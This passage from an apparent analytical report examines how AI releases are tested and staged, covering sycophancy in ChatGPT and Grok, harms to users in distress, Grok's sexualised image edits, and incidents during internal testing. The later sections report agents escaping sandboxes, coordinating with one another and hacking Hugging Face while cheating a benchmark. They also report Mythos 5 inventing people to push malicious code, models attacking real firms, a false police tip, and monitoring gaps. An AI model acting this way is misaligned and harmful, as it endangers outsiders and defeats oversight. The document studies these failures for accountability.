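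The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised, and all the participants lived in the United States. But the result is directly relevant to A/B tests, because a company that asked these participants which model they preferred would have chosen the one that made them less willing to repair the relationship. Changing the tone would probably not have solved the problem, because in another of the experiments sycophantic answers had similar effects whether they sounded warm or neutral.

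Some people also keep preferring a model after its flaw becomes well known. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, roughly 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. They may have valued many things about it besides its agreeableness, but a company could not rely on their ratings to decide whether the model was good for them.

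For harms that develop slowly, a longer test may help more than a larger one. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautioned that this was a correlation. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. But if heavy use does harm some people, a developer who treats users' daily return as a good sign in an A/B test would count part of the harm as success.

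### The same problem at xAI

In November 2025, xAI gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users for two weeks without announcing it. In blind comparisons, users preferred Grok 4.1's answers to the previous model's 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025).

xAI did test for sycophancy, with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The new model went along with the user 19% or 23% of the time, depending on whether it reasoned before answering, compared with 7% for Grok 4. It also lied more often under pressure, as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows. The version that reasons lied in 49% of cases on the MASK test, just inside the company's limit of one in two. xAI released the model on 17 November.

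These figures do not prove that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic. The live comparison may not have been against Grok 4, and xAI had also tried to make the new model more creative and better at emotional conversations. Still, the case shows that having a test for a flaw is not enough. xAI knew that sycophancy had roughly tripled since Grok 4, but it had no published limit that would have blocked the release.

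Between 17 and 20 November, users found that Grok gave absurd praise to Elon Musk, who runs xAI. For example, it claimed that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. VentureBeat reported that Grok was often much more critical when people asked the same questions about Bill Gates. Perhaps few people in the two-week trial had asked such questions, or xAI had changed something before the final release. Once the first examples spread, many people looked for more. A small, unannounced trial doesn't prompt that kind of search, so it can miss a flaw that the public finds within days.

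### Whether behaviour now blocks a launch

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or staff judgement would be enough evidence, even when A/B test results looked good. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to expert checks, add tests for sycophancy and publish the known limitations of each update.

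OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try models before launch and give direct feedback. Volunteers know they have a new model and can explain what bothers them, so they might have identified the flattery that the ratings had not revealed. But they are also likely to be enthusiasts, and few people in a crisis would sign up to test a chatbot. OpenAI promised the phase only "in some cases", so it could skip it for any given launch.

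OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic and used early A/B tests to measure sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This is a much better use of an A/B test, because a flattering answer now counts against the new version even if the user liked it.

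However, OpenAI released GPT-5 with other known flaws. The main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of threatening hate speech. It was also worse at following a system prompt when other instructions conflicted with it, a serious weakness if a company relies on the prompt to fix a flaw. OpenAI promised improvements after launch. While the public used the model, OpenAI also kept working on how ChatGPT treated people in distress, and it reported that an October update cut unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%.

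An update in August 2026 came closer to testing the promise. OpenAI simulated long, difficult conversations about self-harm and found that 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke its safety policy, a statistically significant increase from 3.3% for the model it was replacing. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the results differed.

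This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The test with real users checked for harmful answers instead of approval, and the simulated conversations were deliberately hard, so their failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. The new model also did better in the simulations than the May 2026 version, which failed in 14.8% of messages.

A test with real users can still miss a large change if the relevant conversations are rare. Suppose one user in a thousand discusses self-harm during the test, and the new model raises the share of these conversations that go badly from 1% to 3%. With 100,000 users in each group, the company would expect one bad conversation with the old model and three with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With ten million in each group, it would expect 100 and 300. OpenAI did not report how many such conversations its experiment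 included, so outsiders cannot judge how reassuring the result was.

There is no well-known case since April 2025 of OpenAI blocking a ChatGPT launch because of sycophancy or personality. In its best-known delay, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 because of concerns about cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model for that reason. But OpenAI may have rejected many versions privately. Companies publish system cards for the models they release, so a version that failed a sycophancy test could be dropped without any public record.

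Commercial pressure also makes the promise harder to keep. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff who want to block a popular version will have to argue against a target that the version would help meet, even though a company can pursue that target without flattering anyone.

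### What staff and trusted testers find

Staff are good at noticing flaws that appear when they use a model for their own work. When OpenAI employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, they immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to discourage this and did not block the launch. That was a sensible response to a harmless flaw, especially since the model had started training before anyone knew the cause.

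A small rollout can miss a flaw that appears mostly in one setting. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. It found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) later traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per answer as under other settings. A small test whose participants rarely chose that personality would have shown little of this habit, and so would an average over all answers. A more dangerous flaw could be just as concentrated, for instance in conversations in one language or with children.

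Anthropic's staff missed three problems with its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. In one case, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, after internal tests suggested that quality would fall only slightly. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later.

The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted old reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce internally, and that one of them hid it in most sessions.

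The third was a line in the system prompt telling Claude to write shorter messages. Anthropic tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem, but a broader test after launch showed a 3% drop in performance. Users' feedback and reproducible examples helped the company identify all three problems. It promised to have more employees use the exact version the public uses, and to introduce risky changes more gradually.

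A better match between the two versions would help only with flaws that staff are likely to encounter. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code for real work, so their tasks resemble those of many customers. OpenAI's engineers are much less typical of ChatGPT's users. They rarely ask it whether to stop taking medication, and they know that the model can be wrong.

Trusted testers miss different problems. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards before launch because its specialists were looking for one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the model's staggered release began with a small group of trusted partners. These partners can find problems that affect their own work, but a few organisations cannot represent the people who will use the model for personal advice. Misaligned actions are easier to find in a narrow pilot than problems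 with personal advice. Anthropic's staff gave early versions of Mythos Preview real tasks and wide permissions, which allowed them to discover that the model was taking passwords.

### Learning from the public

OpenAI has argued for gradual release in various forms since GPT-2. It says that no company can predict every problem, and that real use reveals what matters to people. By 2025, many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said had been much less common a year earlier. Tests it wrote before that change would have missed some of the resulting problems. Keeping the model inside the company longer would not have helped much, because employees would not have used it in the same way.

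The usual objection to small rollouts is that the company tests its product on people who have not agreed to take part. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and xAI described its trial as a "silent rollout". The people who bear the risk may also differ from those who benefit. For example, the same update could give an engineer a better coding assistant and encourage another user's delusions.

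Gradual release is easiest to defend when the company could not reasonably have found the flaw in any other way. The Claude Code bug is a fairly good example because so many kinds of test missed it. Sycophancy is a poor example because researchers had described it years earlier, a test for it already existed, and OpenAI's own staff had discussed it. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had looked into how vulnerable people used its models in 2020. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from chatbots that try to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

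Withdrawing a model also doesn't reverse what people did on its advice. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) asked how OpenAI had informed people that they had received such answers, and noted that the company had not arranged for anyone to verify its fixes independently. OpenAI could have put a notice on every conversation with the faulty version, which would have taken little effort and reached people who never read the company's blog.

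A fair comparison requires users not to know which version they have, but an AI company could still ask their permission. Patients in drug trials agree to take part without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo. However, volunteers differ from everyone else. If people in distress never join a trial, they will first use the model at full release, when a flaw can affect all of them at once.

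A company could therefore set a rule for when to stop, start with volunteers, and then widen access slowly. It might pause if the new version approves dangerous plans more often than the old one, however much people like it. If OpenAI had held the GPT-4o update at 5% of users for three days, the flattery could have reached at most about 25 million of its 500 million weekly users in that time. Nobody knows whether that group would have complained loudly enough, but it would have been large enough for OpenAI to measure how often the model praised bad ideas.

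## Incidents in consumer products

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If OpenAI had limited the GPT-4o update to 25 million users, the group would still have included about 37,500 such people each week. The hypothetical company's four hundred engineers would include fewer than one, even if engineers talked to chatbots about suicide as often as the public does.

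### Users in distress

OpenAI published that estimate in October 2025 with two others, for signs of psychosis or mania and for unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In the same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to the marketing news site WERSM. By the middle of 2026 the number was almost a billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). If the percentages stayed the same, each group grew by about a quarter:

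| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total.

The table counts users in distress, not model failures. Someone who mentions a suicide plan counts the same whether the model answers kindly and gives a crisis line or encourages the plan. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any product with a billion users will have many who are ill or desperate. In the expected-harm formula, the figures help estimate exposure but not how often the flaw appears.

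The estimates are also rough. OpenAI warned that when conversations are this rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the results a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find most of them. For example, a detector might recognise 90% of users with signs of psychosis and wrongly flag one in a thousand other users. Among a million users, 700 of whom show such signs, it would flag 630 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so the true numbers could be well above or below those in the table.

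### How often ChatGPT answered badly

OpenAI gave more detail on the October update to GPT-5, which cut unsuitable answers by 65–80% in real use. It also ran automated tests and asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o:

| Subject | Reduction in real use | Unsuitable answers in hard tests, before and after | Reduction from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73%, then 8% | 39% |
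| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23%, then 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50%, then 3% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement, so the gain is unlikely to come only from a favorable choice of test. But none of them measures the failure rate in ordinary use. The 9% for suicide, for instance, comes from deliberately hard conversations. The clinicians also agreed on only 71–77% of answers, so a different panel might have counted a different number of failures.

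The missing rate of unsuitable answers before the update matters for a release decision. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which would be 500,000 a day if users sent a billion messages. If one in 100 of these got an unsuitable answer before the update, a 65% reduction would have cut the daily number from 5,000 to 1,750. At one in 10,000, it would have fallen from 50 to about 18. Both would be worth fixing, but the higher rate would justify delaying a launch much longer.

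Growth in users offsets some of the improvement. With a quarter more users and a 65% lower rate of bad answers, the total falls by about 56%. It would return to its old level only if ChatGPT had nearly three times as many users.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, but did not say what score would stop a launch. It evidently considered problems in a few of every ten thousand messages important enough to check for before each launch, given how many people use ChatGPT.

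### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of telling people ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also cite bad tax advice and the collection of children's data. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

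Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Its attorney general said OpenAI had "allowed a dangerous product to reach millions of Floridians", PBS reported. A large audience makes such cases easier to bring, because even a very rare failure will produce the few victims a state needs for a complaint. But those few victims would not be evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous than a chatbot with a tenth of its users.

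The states do not have to show that failures are common to argue that OpenAI misled people. A company that advertises a product as safe for children can face legal trouble even if the product harms very few of them. The states also cite evidence about what OpenAI knew, including whistleblowers' statements, and argue that it rushed from one release to the next without enough testing. These are still allegations, but if courts accept them, a company that knows of a rare but severe flaw will have a reason to describe it plainly to parents, not only in a system card.

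OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The company also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

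Perfection is an unreasonable standard, and the company is right that most teenagers use ChatGPT for ordinary things. But average use is a poor guide to how the teenagers most at risk use it. If 99 in every 100 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other spent seven hours, the average would be about 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also talk to it about suicide.

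Some of the claims have little to do with the number of consumers. The suits also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. A court could accept or reject that claim regardless of whether it finds that OpenAI misled parents.

#### Errors in guessing a user's age

Protections for teenagers depend on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI uses a tool to predict users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain, according to its statement in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

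Errors that look minor in a trial can affect many children after a full launch. Suppose the tool confidently mistakes 2% of minors for adults. It would misclassify about one minor in a trial with 50, but a million in an app with 50 million. The company can reduce this number by requiring more confidence before the tool treats anyone as an adult, but then more adults get the restricted version. If that happened to 5% of 900 million adults, 45 million would be restricted by mistake.

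For an app that helps with homework and recipes, misclassifying a million minors as adults might be tolerable, because the adult version gives them mostly the same answers. If the company wanted to add sexual content for adults, the same error could be a good reason not to launch that content to everyone. The company could still offer it to adults who had proved their age with an identity document, because very few of the misclassified minors would be in that group.

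### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, gave users a feature for altering photos of real people with Grok. Users made images including pictures of people without their clothes, in bikinis and in sexual poses, according to Newswav. They could use the feature on strangers' photos, and many used it on photos of women and children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards".

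Because Grok posted the images publicly on X, outsiders could count them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With help from AI, the CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. That share implies a total of about three million sexualised images in 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

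*Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (The New York Times, 2026) gives a more conservative estimate that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The newspaper's journalists used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The estimates are compatible because the newspaper counted only women, while the CCDH also counted men and children.

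An earlier analysis gives some support to the lower figure. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About 81% of those people appeared to be women, so roughly 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. The analysis measured minimal clothing rather than sexualisation, so the close match with 41% may be partly luck.

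The CCDH's figure for children is less precise. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group judged every child's age correctly. The CCDH also did not look at users' requests or the original photos, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some adults may have edited photos of themselves, so the three million images are not all evidence of abuse.

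#### Breadth multiplied the harm but did not create it

Finding this flaw did not require a large audience, as finding a one-in-a-million wrong answer would. A random sample of 20 images like those users requested would have had a less than one-in-a-billion chance of containing no sexualised images. About one in 200 images was a sexualised image of a child, so a sample of 600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Grok posted about 290 images a minute on average, so it posted 600 in roughly two minutes.

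An internal pilot could have missed the flaw, because few employees would ask a company tool to undress a colleague, or admit that they had. But testers who tried to misuse the feature would probably have found the flaw within hours. One sexualised image of a real child is enough to block a release even to ten people. Releasing the feature to millions turned the flaw into an emergency in several countries.

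Even one day's delay in fixing the flaw was harmful. Grok posted an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day over the 11 days. If X had offered the feature to 1% of users and they had used it in the same way, the figure would have been about 2,700 a day.

#### Restricting the feature to paying users

X first threatened to punish users who prompted Grok to make illegal content. By 6 January, Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action and the European Commission had denounced Grok, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users.

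A payment barrier helps somewhat because it reduces the number of people who can use the feature, and a bank card makes an abuser easier to identify. If paying customers had made 5% of the images and continued at the same rate, the barrier would have cut the total from 273,000 images a day to about 14,000.

However, paying for a subscription is no evidence of good intentions. Losing access also gave the people in the photos no direct protection, because someone else could still pay to edit their picture. The wrong dose of medicine, by contrast, mainly threatens families who use the app. When a flaw harms bystanders, restricting access protects them only if it keeps out the people who would abuse the product. X could have done more for the people in the photos by turning the feature off for everyone until it had better safeguards.

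Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok, and British prime minister Keir Starmer called the situation disgusting and shameful, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). On 14 January, X added technical limits on edits that undress people.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, began investigating X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom had only reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

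The News International, citing Reuters, reported that despite the safeguards, Grok still produced sexualised images in tests, even when the user said the person depicted had not consented. Ofcom also found that some people could reach pornography on X without verifying their age, and the company changed its systems to block them. In October, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok.

Some of the images also remained online after the restrictions. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still available on X on 15 January, and people could open some images by their direct address after X had removed the posts. If the same share held for all 23,000, nearly 7,000 were still online.

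### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations keep public databases of harm involving AI, mostly drawn from news reports. A company can search them for flaws it has not thought of, but they are much less useful for estimating how common a flaw is.

A single entry in a count of incidents can represent almost any amount of harm. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, covers about three million images. An entry about one wrong answer from a shop's chatbot would add just as much to the count. The Grok summary also describes all the images as non-consensual, which goes beyond what the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) established. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that the monitor does not represent its official views.

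Databases of news reports also don't record how many times each product was used. Suppose one chatbot has a billion users and 100 recorded incidents, while another has a million users and one incident. The smaller chatbot has ten times as many recorded incidents per user. Journalists pay more attention to famous products. If they report one in 1,000 of the larger chatbot's failures and only one in 10,000 of the smaller one's, the smaller chatbot fails 100 times as often per user.

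The cause of an incident is often unclear too. If more than a million people a week discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT, some of them will die by suicide even if the model responds well to all of them. So the number of deaths that follow a conversation with ChatGPT will rise as more people use it, whether or not it contributes to any of them. To find out whether the chatbot made things worse, researchers would need the conversations, some knowledge of the person's life, and a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

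The Grok estimates are more useful than a list of incidents because they start from a random sample of known size. The same method works poorly for ChatGPT because its conversations are private, so outsiders depend on figures that OpenAI chooses to publish. A developer could make its incident reports more informative by stating how many conversations on the same subject the model handled in the same period, and how many of those a grader checked.

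### Remedies after release

When a flaw has already reached the public, speed matters more than it does before launch, because the number of people affected grows every day. The recent cases differ widely in how long the remedy took and in whom it left exposed:

| Remedy | Example | Time from release | Who stayed exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | ChatGPT after the GPT-4o update | About 5 days | All users, to flaws in the earlier version |
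| Narrower access | Grok's image editing for paying users only | 11 days | Anyone whose photo a paying user chose |
| New safeguard | Grok's limits on undressing people | 16 days | People targeted by requests that got past the limits |
| Retraining | GPT-5's update on users in distress | At least 7 weeks | Users whose conversations the new model still handled badly |

How long each fix took depended on how quickly the company decided to act as well as how hard the work was. Returning to an earlier version is usually fastest, because the company has already built and tested it. This works best when the latest version introduced the flaw. OpenAI's earlier models also gave bad answers to people in distress, often more of them than GPT-5 did, so OpenAI had no better version to restore and had to train one. That took months of work with more than 170 clinicians.

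X was in an easier position because its users had managed without the new editing feature until 29 December and would have lost little if X had removed it. Before adding a feature, a company can make sure that it can switch the feature off without withdrawing the whole model.

Narrowing access can be a good temporary remedy if the remaining users can prevent the harm. The company whose model gives wrong doses of children's medicine could block dose questions in the public app but keep answering them for pharmacists, who would notice a dangerous dose. Narrowing access is harder when the flaw affects users in distress, because a company cannot tell from a sign-up form who will be in crisis next month, and closing someone's account during a crisis might take away a source of support.

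OpenAI instead restricted access conversation by conversation. When a user's messages become sensitive, ChatGPT can pass them from the model the user chose to one that handles such subjects more safely. Other users keep the model they chose, so the company does not have to inconvenience programmers, for example, to protect people in distress. The system has to recognise distress from what people write, so someone who hides it will stay with the original model.

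## Incidents in internal use and testing

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, and only the company's staff could run it. Restricting access to a model therefore does not always make its flaws less urgent to fix.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that year in which models acted against outsiders during testing or internal use. Most of those outsiders could not have known the model was running.

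### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The models were supposed to have narrow permissions. According to OpenAI's technical report, they worked as agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access, and could install software only through one internal service. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for cyberattacks.

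The agents got out through the software service. Agents in earlier training and tests had already done so, and OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave messages for one another. An internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test. They decide that it can continue |
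| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the software service. OpenAI shuts it down and repairs it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were responsible, then tells the public |

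The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of part of its systems and copied four private code repositories. They also collected 14 login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, published by The Stack, describes further victims. OpenAI's customers lost no data, but after 13 July the agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

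The agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they predicted in their reasoning that the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

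The number of human users would have been a poor measure of exposure here, because a few researchers had started many long runs. The runs were also not independent, since an agent that found a way in could tell the others. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning, but their refusals could not protect Hugging Face while other agents continued.

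OpenAI detected the activity 11 days after the agents got back online. It was already using monitors to read the reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what these agents did, and its earlier monitor had been much worse at detecting misbehaviour that its instructions did not mention.

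An earlier alert might not have stopped the attack. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test run. The people who handled the July outage did not understand the importance of messages another team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decisions of May and June, which matter most for judging how well a company supervises internal use, fell outside that period.

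### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents wider permissions than OpenAI had given its own. To learn what a capable attacker could do with a model, its staff allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data.

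Across 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another person suspected that a file was malicious and opened it only on an isolated machine. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

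The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. A flaw this common under these conditions can appear even when few people have access to the model. The figure is an unreliable estimate of the underlying rate, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some faulty prompts also made the intended solution look impossible, but agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

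#### The gap between answers and actions

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that mattered in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They recreated the moment before the model submitted its malicious code, with a simulator in place of the internet, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

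After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. With a section also added telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

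A company that tested these models by asking them questions could therefore conclude that the flaw was minor and give the models broader permissions. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often the models would attack real people, since everything in it was simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers thought this might be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

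### What Anthropic found in its records

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and it added a fourth in September. An outside partner had built all of the tests. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The cyber safeguards were off, as in the UK institute's test.

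Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that they were real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model scanned about 9,000 targets.

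The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and found no other cases of similar severity.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or one in every 69 million transcripts in that larger search. This average over all internal use conceals the flaw almost completely, and few companies would delay even a very large public launch over a rate that low. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, and far fewer came from a security test with no solution inside its permitted scope. When Anthropic recreated such a test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos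 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

#### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a milder group of cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, obtained restricted data and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

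The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that had received a false tip about an unsolved murder from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model sent the tip through the department's website on 18 July, posing as someone who knew about the case. The tip was marked as spam and does not seem to have diverted any police resources. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays from other outlets that Anthropic did not discover it for more than two months. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The department called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

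Police could have spent those 81 days investigating an innocent person if a false tip had been more convincing. They also had no reason to complain to Anthropic, because nothing indicated where the tip had come from. By contrast, when an update made ChatGPT's answers flattering in April 2025, users knew which company to blame, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that had been publicly available since October 2025, and agents are ordinarily allowed to fill in web forms. The number of users does matter for this flaw. If a browsing agent submitted one false form in every 100,000 tasks, a company that gave it 1,000 internal tasks a day would expect one false form every 100 days, while a public service that handled 10 million tasks a day would expect 100 every day.

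### Few users and many outsiders

| Incident | Who was using the model | Outsiders affected | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's research staff | Hugging Face, some of its users and other technology companies | 11 days after the agents got back online |
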